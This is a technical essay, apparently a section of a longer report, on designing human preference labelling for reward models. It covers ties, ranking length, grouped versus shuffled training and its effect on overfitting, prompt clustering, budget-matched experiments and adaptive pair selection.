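However, dropping ties exaggerates the difference between two responses. If the better response would win 75% of forced choices, the same labeller ties 19% of the time when ties are allowed, close to the 18% in the memory study. The better response wins 79% of the remaining choices, and a reward model trained only on those would overestimate the score difference by about a fifth. Ties show that two responses are close, so discarding them, as the InstructGPT team did, loses information.

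Excluding ties also raises agreement figures, because it removes the hardest comparisons. Luo and colleagues report that rankings by a pair of annotators were more than 97% consistent with the majority vote of all their experts. This figure can't be compared with the 73% for pairwise choices on text, because the annotators judged images and each pair discussed their ranking until they agreed.

The discussions reduced disagreement. In a controlled comparison with annotators who worked alone, the rate of complete agreement on how well the edits preserved the image improved by 12.12%. But discussion takes two people's time. If their errors are independent, averaging their impressions halves the variance of the error and so doubles the information in the ranking. Two separate rankings would do the same without the time spent talking. Discussion makes sense for a benchmark, where every answer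 should be right, but for training data two independent rankings are usually a better use of annotators' time, unless they often catch each other's mistakes.

### Seeing several responses at once

Seeing a list may also make people more accurate. A labeller who sees only two answers to a history question may not notice that one gives the wrong date. If the labeller sees five answers, and four give 1912 while one gives 1921, they are likely to check the date. If this raised s from 1 to 1.1, the gain for nine responses would rise from 2.2 to 2.7.

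Context affects judgement, as Ziegler and colleagues found when labellers in an early version of their task rated each text from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted during training as they got used to the new model's output. Comparing responses removes this problem, whether there are two or nine, because a labeller who has become stricter is equally strict with every response on the screen. The particular advantage of a list over a pair is that more responses give the labeller more chances to spot a difference.

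Cross-checking can mislead a labeller when all the responses come from one language model, because most of them may contain the same mistake. The labeller may then mark down the one correct answer because it differs from the rest. This is less likely when different people judge pairs independently, since some of them will see the correct answer next to only one wrong one.

A response's position on the screen can also influence its rank. Suppose the first of two responses gets a half-point bonus for being shown first, so that it wins 62% of the time against an equally good one. If the developer shuffles the order, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their final evaluations, the bonus no longer favours any particular response, but it still adds noise. Evenly matched responses then provide about 12% less information. Recording the order and including the bonus in the model cuts the loss to 6%.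 A ranking of nine has nine positions instead of two, so the developer has more effects to estimate. The display order can also be used to check labellers. If it is random, a careful labeller's final rankings should be unrelated to it, while the rankings of someone who leaves most responses where they started will clearly follow it.

### Ranking after rating

InstructGPT's labellers rated each output before ranking the list. Rating first makes a labeller read every response properly, including those that will end up near the bottom. But the ranking adds little to the ratings if labellers just sort by them.

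Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that ratings and pairwise preferences often disagreed about which of two responses was better. If this disagreement also occurs when people rate and then rank responses in one sitting, the ranking is at least partly a separate judgement. It may not occur there, because labellers who can still see their ratings have a reason to keep the ranking consistent with them.

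A developer who stores both the ratings and the ranking can count how often the ranking reverses the order of the ratings. If reversals are rare, the ranking matters mainly where ratings tie. Ties could be common, since Ziegler and colleagues warned that ratings can cluster at a few values, such as 7 and 8 out of 10.

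## Overfitting when pairs are shuffled, and training on each prompt as one unit

In theory, splitting a ranking of nine responses into pairs loses about 12% of its information. Ouyang and colleagues got a much worse result when they trained the reward model for InstructGPT. They first tried shuffled training, which treats each pair as a separate example and shuffles the pairs across the dataset, and the model overfitted in a single pass. They then switched to grouped training, which puts all the pairs from one prompt into the same update. The overfitting stopped, and they report "much improved validation accuracy and log loss".

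The cause of the overfitting matters to anyone paying annotators. If the model overfits because of the order in which the training program processes the pairs, a developer can fix that at no cost, and the rankings remain as valuable as before. If the rankings themselves cause it, long rankings are a worse use of annotators' time than the effective numbers indicate.

### What the InstructGPT team did

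The team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on rankings of four to nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts. Each batch contained 64 prompts, which would give 2,304 derived pairs if every ranking had nine responses. The number was usually lower because the rankings varied in length and the team dropped tied pairs. In preliminary experiments, models of this size had been stable across a wide range of learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update), and changing the final rate by up to 50% made little difference. The team trained for one epoch. Extra epochs quickly raised the loss on the validation data, which came from users who had contributed nothing to the training set.

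Ouyang and colleagues don't say how much grouping improved the reward model. Neither their account of the method nor their appendix on reward model training gives an accuracy, loss or batch size for a shuffled run. The closest figures come from an experiment in which they split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the final model was about as accurate, grouping can't have added more than about 22 percentage points to its accuracy, and it may have added far less.

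Ouyang and colleagues put less emphasis on overfitting in the conference version of the paper. They discuss it in an appendix and justify grouping in the main text only by its computational efficiency.

### How grouped training works

To train on a ranking of nine responses as one unit, the program runs the model once on each response, together with the prompt, and gets nine scores. It computes the Bradley-Terry loss from the difference in scores for each of the 36 pairs, then averages the 36 losses. It combines this average with those from the other prompts in the batch and updates the model once.

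Running the model takes nearly all the computing time, while the subtractions take almost none. Nine responses need nine evaluations when grouped, but 72 when their 36 pairs are handled separately, because each pair needs two. Four responses need 4 evaluations when grouped and 12 otherwise. For K responses, grouping cuts the number of evaluations by a factor of K−1. If all 33,207 rankings had nine responses, an epoch would take about 299,000 evaluations with grouping and 2.4 million without. This saving would be a good reason to group the pairs even if shuffling did no harm.

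Grouping also changes how each update affects the scores. In the earlier example, the model scores A at 1.39, B at 0.69 and C at 0, and the labeller ranks them in that order. The pair "A over B" pushes A up and B down by 1/3, the probability the model gave to the opposite result. "B over C" pushes B up and C down by 1/3, and "A over C" pushes A up and C down by 1/5. In a grouped update, the two pushes on B cancel, leaving +0.53 for A, 0 for B and −0.53 for C before averaging. In shuffled training, the three pairs usually fall into different updates. One update lowers B's score and another raises it, perhaps thousands of updates later. Each time, the model may change the score by giving weight to some accidental detail of B's wording.

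### Four possible causes

In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues attribute the overfitting to repeated data. Each response in a ranking of K appears in K−1 pairs, so shuffled training can use it in K−1 separate updates, or three for a ranking of four and eight for a ranking of nine. Their model tended to overfit after one epoch, so they reason that repeating data within an epoch also makes it overfit.

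On a first pass over new data, the model predicts each comparison before it trains on it, so every correction reflects how well the model predicts examples it hasn't seen. But when a response comes up again, the model may predict the result partly from memory. In shuffled training, repeats start early. With rankings of nine, a response that comes up a tenth of the way through the epoch has a 52% chance of having appeared already, and its prompt has a 97% chance. With rankings of four, the chances are 19% and 41%.

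Still, a repeat of this kind is probably less harmful than a second epoch, which shows the model exactly the same comparisons. Shuffled training shows it the same response compared with a new one, which provides some new information. A ranking of nine responses split into pairs is worth 10.8 independent choices, much more than one.

Shuffling can also increase the number of updates. With 64 prompts per batch, grouped training makes about 519 updates in an epoch. Assuming 64 pairs per batch, shuffled training on the same prompts would make about 3,113 updates if every ranking had four responses and 18,679 if every ranking had nine. Those totals are equal to six and 36 epochs of grouped training. At the same learning rate, the model could end up much further from its starting point. The team's reward models were stable across a wide range of learning rates, which counts somewhat against this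 explanation, but the team doesn't give the range.

The paper's main explanation is that comparisons from one labelling task are "very correlated". A labeller's mistake about one response in a ranking of nine affects eight derived pairs, but grouping doesn't change those labels. If every ranking has the same length, grouped and shuffled training also have the same total loss over the dataset, apart from a constant factor. They therefore share the same minimum, and a model trained all the way to it would overfit equally in either case. So the dependence among the labels can't by itself explain why grouping helped, though it could make repetition more harmful. A model that has memorised "A over B" and "B over C" can predict "A over C" without having learned anything that applies to other responses.

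Finally, shuffled training gives longer rankings more weight. If half the prompts had nine ranked responses and half had four, the longer rankings would supply 86% of the pairs. Averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs gives each prompt equal weight but somewhat reduces statistical precision.

| Possible cause | Shuffled training | Grouped training with averaged loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Each response in up to K−1 updates | Each response in one update |
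| Extra updates per epoch | 3,113 to 18,679, at 64 pairs per batch | 519, at 64 prompts per batch |
| Dependent labels | One mistake affects up to K−1 pairs | The same |
| Unequal weights | A ranking of nine counts six times as much as a ranking of four | All rankings count equally |

Lambert explains the InstructGPT result somewhat differently. He says the comparisons are correlated because they share a prompt, and that without averaging, prompts with more responses would contribute more to the total loss. Grouping also gives each prompt one update instead of spreading it across many batches, which he says reduces overfitting to individual prompts. Ouyang and colleagues' footnote is about how often the model trains on each response, while Lambert is concerned with how often it trains on each prompt. If the pairs from a ranking of nine responses are shuffled, the model trains on each response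 eight times and on the prompt 36 times.

The two versions lead to different predictions. If repeated prompts cause the overfitting, it could still occur when a developer shuffles only pairs with no response in common. But a reward model can't reduce its loss just by recognising a prompt, because raising all nine scores by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The model would have to memorise what kind of response did well on that prompt, for example that the labeller preferred the short ones. That seems possible, but it requires more than remembering that one particular response won.

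### What other developers found

In *HRLAIF*, the closest thing to a replication, Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (2024) found that their reward model overfitted easily when they shuffled all the preference pairs. They cite the InstructGPT result and use the same remedy, putting all the pairs from a prompt into one batch and scoring each response once. They don't give figures either.

They collected nine responses to each of about 18,500 prompts, so most prompts had nearly equal weight even before averaging, though ties would have made some difference. Unequal weights are therefore an unlikely explanation for their result.

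Li and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the responses two at a time rather than rank them, and it judged each pair twice with the order swapped. A mistake about a response in one comparison didn't have to recur in the next, so the labels were probably less dependent on one another than those from a human ranking. They weren't fully independent, because one language model made all the judgements, and it tended to favour detailed, attractively written answers even when they were wrong. An improved version of the method also sorted answers to maths and multiple-choice questions into correct and incorrect, and derived many of the comparisons from those categories. The result therefore weakens the case against rankings themselves but doesn't settle the question.

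The labels contained many errors that the model could memorise. When people checked samples of them, excluding ties, they agreed with 58.6% of the labels from the basic method and 68.4% from the improved one.

Reward models for images have had a similar problem with overfitting, but their developers treated it differently. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images for each prompt and collected 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, about 15 per prompt. They report "rapid convergence and consequent overfitting". Their loss is an average over individual pairs, and they don't mention grouping the pairs by prompt. Instead, they froze part of the network, leaving its parameters unchanged during training. Freezing 70% of the transformer layers gave the best accuracy.

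Freezing leaves the model with fewer parameters for memorising individual examples, whatever caused the overfitting, so its success doesn't show which cause was at work. Xu and colleagues also found that their training was sensitive to both the learning rate and the batch size, which is more suggestive because one would expect it if the number and size of the updates mattered. The InstructGPT team didn't have this difficulty with the learning rate, but their model was very different.

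*DreamReward* (2024), a paper on generating three-dimensional objects from text, describes the same overfitting with rankings of nine objects per prompt. Its developers also froze layers, in this case 80% of them. But the paper isn't strong independent evidence, since they built their reward model on ImageReward and describe the overfitting in almost the same words as the ImageReward paper.

Later work on the ImageReward rankings suggests that a partly frozen model can tolerate several passes over the data. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a small vision-language model for three epochs on pairs derived from those rankings. It updated only the last nine layers of the language model, about a third of its parameters, and froze the part that processes images. The model matched the best published results on the held-out test set. Every experiment used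 three epochs, so the results don't show whether one epoch would have worked better.

Freezing part of a reward model can help even when there are few pairs per prompt. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a reward model for images built on top of one for text, and reports that freezing the text part generally improved accuracy, especially when a judgement depended on knowledge or language quality. The preference data ranked at most three responses, with an edited response above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. Each ranking gave two or three pairs, so a response appeared in at most two. Even if Meta's developers had shuffled these pairs, each response would have been repeated much less than in rankings of nine.

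*UltraFeedback* (2023) counts batches in pairs rather than prompts. It describes a reward model with 13 billion parameters, trained for one epoch in batches of 512 pairs, or 1,024 responses. Counting two responses for every pair suggests that the program scored each pair separately, without reusing scores. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the risk of overfitting depends on how many pairs share a response and how quickly the model memorises them.

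### Overfitting without rankings

Reward models can overfit quickly even without rankings from labellers. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes reward models that memorised their data so heavily that performance collapsed on a second epoch. The developers trained in two stages, first for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples, then at a lower learning rate on about 350,000 better ones.

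Cohere's developers also packed several pairs into one training sequence to fill the space that short texts would leave empty. They blocked the model from using one example while processing another. The packed pairs don't have to share a prompt, so packing alone, unlike grouped training, doesn't prevent a response from coming up again in later updates.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) trace one-epoch overfitting to the loss function in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, a follow-up to their earlier theory of rankings. They give an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first option has a 73% chance of winning that single comparison. Whichever option wins, the loss keeps falling as the model moves the two scores further apart, so full training makes the difference infinite. The model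 then assigns probability 1 to the winner of that one comparison being the better option, which is wrong 27% of the time.

Their analysis also suggests why stopping early helps. If all the scores start out equal, a single training step changes each option's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. The score of an option that rarely appears in the data hardly changes, and the model stays uncertain about it. For a ranking of five responses, wins minus losses are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 from best to worst, so one grouped update changes the scores in those proportions. Further updates on the same ranking would keep spreading the scores apart.

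By this argument, rankings are easier to memorise than separate choices among the same responses. Some set of scores always fits a ranking perfectly, so a flexible model can push its training loss towards zero. Separate choices may contain a cycle, which no scores can fit, and the average loss for a cycle of three can't fall below 0.69, the loss from guessing. This limits how confident the model can become. There is no such limit when each choice comes from a fresh prompt, because a single choice can't contradict itself.

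Zhu and colleagues also tested their explanation on language data. They took pairs from a dataset of helpful and harmless responses and treated the scores from a large reward model as the true ones. They drew each pair's label at random according to its Bradley-Terry probability, then trained three smaller reward models on these labels. Standard training began to overfit after one or two epochs. The experiment used no rankings and the label errors were independent, so repeating the same pairs was enough to cause overfitting.

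Their remedy is to soften the labels after each epoch by replacing each one with a weighted average of the old label and the model's own prediction. With the weights they used for language data, a label of 1 for a response that the model prefers with probability 0.6 becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The test loss then kept falling until training converged. Cohere's developers also used softened labels, such as 0.999 instead of 1 for their most reliable pairs, but they don't describe updating them after each epoch.

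In contrast, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why RLHF makes answers longer, trained some reward models for five epochs and found that accuracy on the evaluation data didn't fall significantly. Its settings imply about four pairs per update, so even its smallest training set of human preferences, with 18,000 examples, would have given about 22,500 updates over five epochs, compared with 18,679 in the shuffled example. Its learning rate was also close to InstructGPT's. So neither repetition nor a large number of updates always reduces accuracy.

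The studies may disagree partly because they use different metrics. Zhu and colleagues measured log loss, as did the InstructGPT team when they warned against extra epochs, while *A Long Way to Go* reports accuracy. Suppose a reward model picks the better response 70% of the time and gives each choice a probability of 70%. Its log loss is 0.61. If it becomes overconfident and gives each choice 95%, its accuracy is still 70%, but its log loss rises to 0.93, worse than the 0.69 from guessing. The results could therefore all be correct if repetition makes models overconfident well before it makes them pick the wrong response more often.

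Overconfidence matters because reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. But it is easier to correct than a loss of accuracy, because dividing all the scores by a suitable constant makes the model less confident without changing which response it prefers. Ouyang and colleagues report that grouping improved accuracy as well as log loss, so overconfidence can't have been their only problem.

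### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these developers published a direct comparison of grouped and shuffled training with everything else held constant. It wouldn't be difficult to run one. Suppose a developer has rankings of nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts. Since all the rankings have the same length, unequal weights can't play any part. The developer could train the same model for one epoch in four ways:

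| Training run | Size of each batch | Updates | Updates using each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped, large batches | 64 prompts (2,304 pairs) | 519 | 1 |
| Grouped, small batches | 2 prompts (72 pairs) | 16,604 | 1 |
| Shuffled, large batches | 2,304 pairs | 519 | Up to 8 |
| Shuffled, small batches | 64 pairs | 18,679 | Up to 8 |

If repetition causes the overfitting, only the two shuffled runs will overfit. If extra updates cause it, the two runs with small batches will overfit, whether or not the pairs are grouped. If it takes both repetition and extra updates, only the shuffled run with small batches will overfit. The developer should repeat each run with several learning rates, since a rate that suits large batches may be too high for small ones, and the effect can look like overfitting.

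A further comparison would test whether repeating prompts causes overfitting even when no response is repeated. From each ranking of nine responses, the developer keeps four pairs that share no responses and drops the response left over. One run shuffles these pairs into batches of 64, and another keeps each prompt's four pairs together, with 16 prompts per batch. Both runs make about 2,076 updates on the same pairs and use each response once. If only the shuffled run overfits, Lambert's emphasis on the shared prompt is justified.

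To test the effect of dependent labels, the developer could use simulated labellers, as Zhu and colleagues did. An existing reward model supplies the true scores. In one version of the data, each response gets a single Gumbel error, which produces Plackett-Luce rankings. In the other, every pair gets new errors, so the labels are independent. The probability that one response beats another is the same in both versions, and only the dependence differs. Training on each version, once with pairs grouped by prompt and once with pairs shuffled, would show whether the dependence does harm by itself or only when the model trains on the same response repeatedly.

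Testing the effect of unequal weights requires a dataset with rankings of different lengths. The developer would train twice with each prompt's pairs grouped together, averaging the loss over those pairs in one run and summing it in the other. The number of updates and the number of times each response is used would be the same in both runs.

In every run, the developer should record accuracy and log loss on new prompts throughout the epoch. With rankings of nine, after the first tenth of a shuffled epoch, most responses in the remaining pairs have already appeared in earlier ones, so overfitting could show well before the epoch ends if repetition causes it. The developer would also need several runs from different random starting points, since the accuracies of InstructGPT's cross-validated reward models had margins of error of up to 0.9 percentage points.

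A developer could use the results to decide what to change. If repetition causes the overfitting, grouping solves it. If extra updates cause it, larger batches or a lower learning rate should also work, though grouping still saves computing time. None of these changes takes more of the annotators' time. But if dependent labels make the model overfit even with grouped training, changing the training program won't be enough, and the developer should ask for shorter rankings or have different people judge the responses.

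## Experiments with a fixed labelling budget: more responses or more prompts

Ranking nine responses was 2.2 times as productive as pairwise choice in the worked example, but that figure does not account for prompt clustering. All 10.8 effective comparisons from the ranking concern the same prompt. If that prompt asks for a bedtime story, the reward model may learn a lot about scoring bedtime stories but very little about scoring tax advice, which it will also have to do.

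### A correction for prompt clustering

Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from one household, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. Suppose m people from one household answer a question, and any two of their answers have correlation r. The variance of their average answer is then 1 + (m−1)r times what it would be for m unrelated people. Their answers therefore count as

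$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent answers. The same formula can serve for judgements on one prompt. Here m is the effective number of comparisons from the earlier sections, and r measures prompt clustering. If r is 0, every comparison counts in full. If r is 1, all the comparisons on a prompt together are worth one. Between these extremes, a single prompt can never be worth more than 1/r comparisons. With r = 0.1 the limit is ten, however many responses the labeller ranks.

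At r = 0.1, a ranking of four responses provides 3.6/1.26 = 2.9 effective comparisons instead of 3.6, and a ranking of nine provides 10.8/1.98 = 5.5 instead of 10.8. Dividing by the times in the worked example gives 0.60 effective comparisons a minute for pairwise choices, 0.87 for rankings of four and 0.67 for rankings of nine. The table shows the same calculation for other values of r.

| Prompt clustering, r | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 9 |
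|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.34 |

Even slight clustering removes the advantage of very long lists. Rankings of nine become worse than rankings of four once r exceeds about 0.03, and worse than pairwise choices once r exceeds about 0.13. Rankings of four remain better than pairwise choices until r reaches about 0.32. At r = 0.1, rankings of three, four and five responses perform about equally well, so a developer who picks a moderate K doesn't need to know r exactly.

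This is a rough approximation. It uses the same r for every pair of judgements on a prompt, although two comparisons between nearly identical responses surely teach the model more similar things than two comparisons between very different ones. Statisticians designed the formula for averages, and a reward model is much more complicated. r probably also changes with the size of the dataset, since a new prompt should matter more to a developer with a thousand prompts than to one with a million. Because m already allows for the labeller's shared errors, r must measure only the remaining repetition, or the calculation will subtract the effect of those errors twice.

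To set r, a developer would have to measure how many pairwise choices on fresh prompts one ranking can replace. One way is to train reward models on increasing numbers of fresh choices, record their accuracy on unseen prompts, and find the point at which they match a model trained on rankings. If each ranking replaces e fresh choices, then

$$r = \frac{m - e}{e\,(m-1)}$$

For example, if 5,000 rankings of four do as well as 14,300 fresh choices, e is 2.86 and r is 0.1. If they do only as well as 10,000, r is 0.31. The same labellers should do both tasks, on responses from the same source. The developer should also use grouped training for the rankings, because otherwise avoidable overfitting would look like prompt clustering. There seems to be no published estimate of r for preference data, so the 0.1 is only an illustration.

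### More prompts against more responses

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They fixed the total number of responses, then divided them among many prompts with two responses each or fewer prompts with three or four. A budget of 48,000 responses could cover 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three or 12,000 with four.

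They trained language models on these datasets without building a reward model. One method, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), uses the whole ranking through a loss that resembles Plackett-Luce. The other, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model only to imitate the top-ranked response. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' responses.

| Language model and method | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses |
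|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, SFT | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, SFT | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Collecting four responses per prompt on half as many prompts always scored higher than collecting two. The same was true with a budget of 6,000 responses, although three responses per prompt did slightly worse than two for LLaMA-7B. Adding prompts also helped, but less than adding responses. For OPT-1.3B trained with PRO on two responses per prompt, going from 12,000 to 24,000 prompts raised the score by 1.0 point, while keeping the 12,000 prompts and adding two responses to each raised it by 2.5 points.

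The number of responses is a fairer measure of the budget than the number of derived pairs, which triples from 24,000 to 72,000 as K goes from two to four. With the timings in the worked example, the three datasets would also take similar amounts of time to label (667, 649 and 653 hours), because the time saved on reading prompts roughly balances the extra time for sorting.

But Song and colleagues used a reward model, rather than human annotators, to rank the responses. They took pairs of responses from a dataset of human choices and added responses from two other language models. The rankings therefore don't reflect any loss of concentration that human annotators might have with longer lists. The reward models used for ranking and for evaluation also came from the same project, so they may have shared some biases.

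The SFT results are another reason to doubt that the finding applies to reward models. SFT learns only from the winning response and ignores the order of the others, yet it gained an average of 1.7 points from having four responses instead of two, across both language models and both budgets, compared with 2.0 points for PRO. Most of PRO's gain could therefore have come from having a better response to imitate, since the best of four is usually better than the best of two. Song and colleagues explain the SFT gains the same way. A reward model doesn't imitate responses, so it wouldn't get that benefit.

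Prompts also differ in how much they add. Song and colleagues measured the variety of a set of prompts by multiplying the square root of their number by the share of distinct two-word sequences in them. They chose the square root by hand. Their models' scores had a nearly linear relationship with this measure, and a much less linear one with the number of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the measure than it seems, because the scores rose more slowly as the dataset grew, so almost any curve that flattens out would fit them better than a straight line in the number of prompts.

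They also tested the idea by adding 6,000 prompts that shared few word sequences with the existing 6,000. Compared with adding prompts at random, this raised the score in five of six cases, mostly by less than one point, and lowered it in the sixth. This filter didn't help much, but a developer who counts near-copies of one request as separate new prompts will overestimate the value of adding prompts.

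### Ranked lists in robot experiments

Researchers who train simulated robots have run more experiments with fixed budgets. Their labellers watch two short clips of a robot's behaviour and choose the better one. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SeqRank, in which the labeller compares each new clip with either the previous clip or the best clip so far. After N choices the labeller has seen N+1 clips, whereas separate pairs would have required 2N clips.

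As in a ranking, some further comparisons can be deduced from the labellers' choices. On average, each choice produces 1.39 pairs when labellers compare each clip with the previous one, and almost two when they compare it with the best so far. The deduced pairs contain no new judgements. If each choice has its own independent error, the original choices already contain all the information about the scores, so any benefit must come from how the model trains or which clips the labeller compares.

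With the number of choices held fixed, comparing each new clip with the best so far raised the average reward across five movement tasks by 29.0% over separate pairs. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from one task, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. Across six object-handling tasks, the average success rate rose from 66% to 82%. Comparing each new clip with the previous one also produced extra pairs but helped much less, with relative gains of 10.3% on the movement tasks and 1.2% on the object-handling tasks. The choice of clip to compare against therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of deduced pairs. Comparing with the current best concentrates the labels on good behaviour, which the robot most needs to recognise.

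The theory in the paper doesn't promise better performance on new clips either. Hwang and colleagues bound the gap between training error and error on new data, allowing for the dependence between pairs. The bound shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta + 1}{S}}$$

where S is the number of pairs and Δ is the largest number of other pairs on which any one pair depends. Deducing more pairs increases both. When labellers compare with the best so far, the bound shrinks at the same rate as for separate pairs. When they compare with the previous clip, it shrinks slightly more slowly.

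The labeller in the main experiments was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Hwang and colleagues also recruited 35 people for a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run. Five trained the cheetah from scratch with 200 choices, and comparing with the best so far gave 47.7% more reward than separate pairs. The other 30 adjusted a cheetah already trained on simulated choices. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 for comparing with the best so far and 2.20 for separate pairs. They found it convenient to have a familiar favourite on the screen. That suggests the format might also save time, which a budget counted in choices does not measure.

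*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) goes further and builds complete rankings. The labeller compares a new clip with the middle clip of the existing list, then with the middle clip of the upper or lower half, and so on until the new clip has a place. The labeller can also declare a tie. Choi and colleagues fixed the total at 500 choices and varied how many went into each list, so this is the closest published test of list length. The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded at two tasks.

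| Choices per list | Pressing a button | Pulling a lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate pairs) | 37% | 70% |
| 2 | 59% | 70% |
| 10 | 54% | 70% |
| 20 | 65% | 93% |
| 50 | 71% | 93% |
| 100 | 67% | 96% |
| 500 (a single list) | 78% | 99% |

The longest list did best on both tasks. This doesn't clearly contradict the prediction that a moderate length wins, because all the clips for a task show the same robot attempting the same thing, so in effect there is only one prompt. A longer list doesn't take choices away from other prompts, and the clustering that r describes can't appear. A longer list does reduce the number of different clips. With 100 choices per list, 500 choices covered about 237 clips instead of 1,000, and from these the method produced about 5,700 pairs. Fewer clips with more connections between them worked better here, but nobody has shown that fewer prompts would work better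 for a chatbot's reward model.

Some of the gain also depended on an unusual loss function, which set the probability of preferring one clip to its score divided by the sum of both scores. Bradley-Terry uses the exponentials of the scores instead. Lists raised the success rate on the lever task from 51% to 58% with the Bradley-Terry loss and from 70% to 96% with the modified loss. On a second task, the rises were from 10% to 23% with Bradley-Terry and from 11% to 52% with the modified loss. On a third, they were from 50% to 66% and from 77% to 79%, respectively. Choi and colleagues also found that splitting their lists into pairs usually worked better than fitting them whole with Plackett-Luce.

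Most of the labels were again simulated, this time with errors added in some tests. Lists were more robust to these errors than separate pairs. On the lever task, lists with 30% of the labels reversed still did better than separate pairs with no errors. However, the simulated errors were equally likely for easy and hard comparisons, while people mostly confuse clips of similar quality. The only human labels in the study came from one of its authors, who made 200 choices for each method on a single task. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the robot succeeded 38% of the time after separate pairs, 41% after SeqRank and 78% after full lists. This result is encouraging, but the labels came from one person who knew what the study was about.

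A budget that counts choices also leaves out the reading time that ranking saves. If a developer gave out the choices of Choi and colleagues as separate tasks, each would take the full 100 seconds of the worked example. Under Bradley-Terry, a choice gives at most one effective comparison, so the labeller would produce at most 0.60 effective comparisons a minute, no more than with fresh prompts. Ranking four responses on one screen would yield 1.10 a minute before any correction for clustering. The lists also slow down collection because each question depends on the previous answer, so several labellers can't build the same list at once.

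Recent work on the length of rankings has been mostly theoretical. Lee and colleagues point out that some earlier guarantees get worse as more options are added, but their improved guarantee is stated in terms of rounds rather than reading time. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the number of ranked responses while holding annotators' time fixed. The small robot study in the section on timing held time fixed, but it didn't isolate the effect of group size.

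### Choosing the next pair adaptively

A developer can use the labels collected so far to decide which pair to show next, instead of asking for a whole ranking. The developer usually looks for pairs whose outcome is uncertain, because a comparison with an obvious winner adds little information.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several ways to choose pairs among 100 simulated items. The baseline was random pairing with a Bradley-Terry fit. The Borda-Copeland method compares all 4,950 pairs and ranks the items by their number of wins. A Swiss tournament pairs items that have similar scores so far. The variant that did best, Swiss InfoGain, prefers pairs with the highest value of p(1−p), where p is the estimated probability that the first item wins. The same quantity measured the information in a pairwise choice in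 the earlier sections.

They judged each method by the correlation between its estimated scores and the true ones. Comparing every pair once gave a correlation of about 0.96. They report that Swiss InfoGain did slightly better with far fewer comparisons, and that it needed 83% fewer than Borda-Copeland and 86% fewer than random pairing to reach similar accuracy.

The size of the saving is doubtful because the paper gives two different budgets for Swiss InfoGain. In the fixed-budget test, it supposedly used about 550 comparisons, like most other methods. In the test with increasing budgets, it needed just under 2,500 on average, and the savings of 83% and 86% are based on that figure. If the second figure also applies to the first test, Swiss InfoGain had more than four times as many comparisons as most other methods. The baseline may also have been weak, since the published procedure fits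 the Bradley-Terry scores with only 20 small steps, which may not be enough when there are few comparisons.

The simulation also differs greatly from reward modelling. It had no prompts or text, and aimed only to order 100 fixed items. With 2,500 comparisons, each item appears in 50. A chatbot's response usually appears in only one pairwise choice or one ranking, and the reward model must generalise from it to other responses.

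A simple calculation suggests that the possible gain per comparison is much smaller when pairs are only moderately uneven. If labellers pick the better of two typical responses 75% of the time, p(1−p) is 0.19, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so perfectly even pairs would give a third more information. Labellers would still read one prompt and two responses, but would probably take longer to decide. If the decision took 30 seconds instead of 10, the whole comparison would take 120 seconds instead of 100, and the gain per minute would fall from 33% to 11%.

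Results with learned reward models are also discouraging. Choi and colleagues tested a method that trains several reward models and asks the labeller about pairs on which the models disagree. Averaged over eight robot tasks, it raised the success rate from 40.4% to 42.5% with 500 labels, but lowered it from 43.8% to 43.0% with 1,000. When they combined it with their ranked lists, it helped on two tasks and hurt on a third. They suspect that the method picked too many similar clips that were hard to tell apart.

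There is a good reason why the most even pairs may be the wrong ones for a reward model. The quantity p(1−p) measures information about separate scores, but a reward model learns how much each feature of a response matters. Suppose two responses differ only in one feature, by an amount x, and the model has to learn the weight w of that feature. The score difference is wx, and the Fisher information about the weight is

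$$x^2\,p(1-p)$$

If x is zero, the responses are evenly matched and comparing them gives no information about the weight. The information is greatest when the score difference is about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A pair that the labeller gets right 75% of the time gives about half as much. With many features, two responses can differ in ways that cancel out and leave their scores equal, so close pairs can still be informative. But a developer who always looks for the closest pair could end up with pairs that barely differ.

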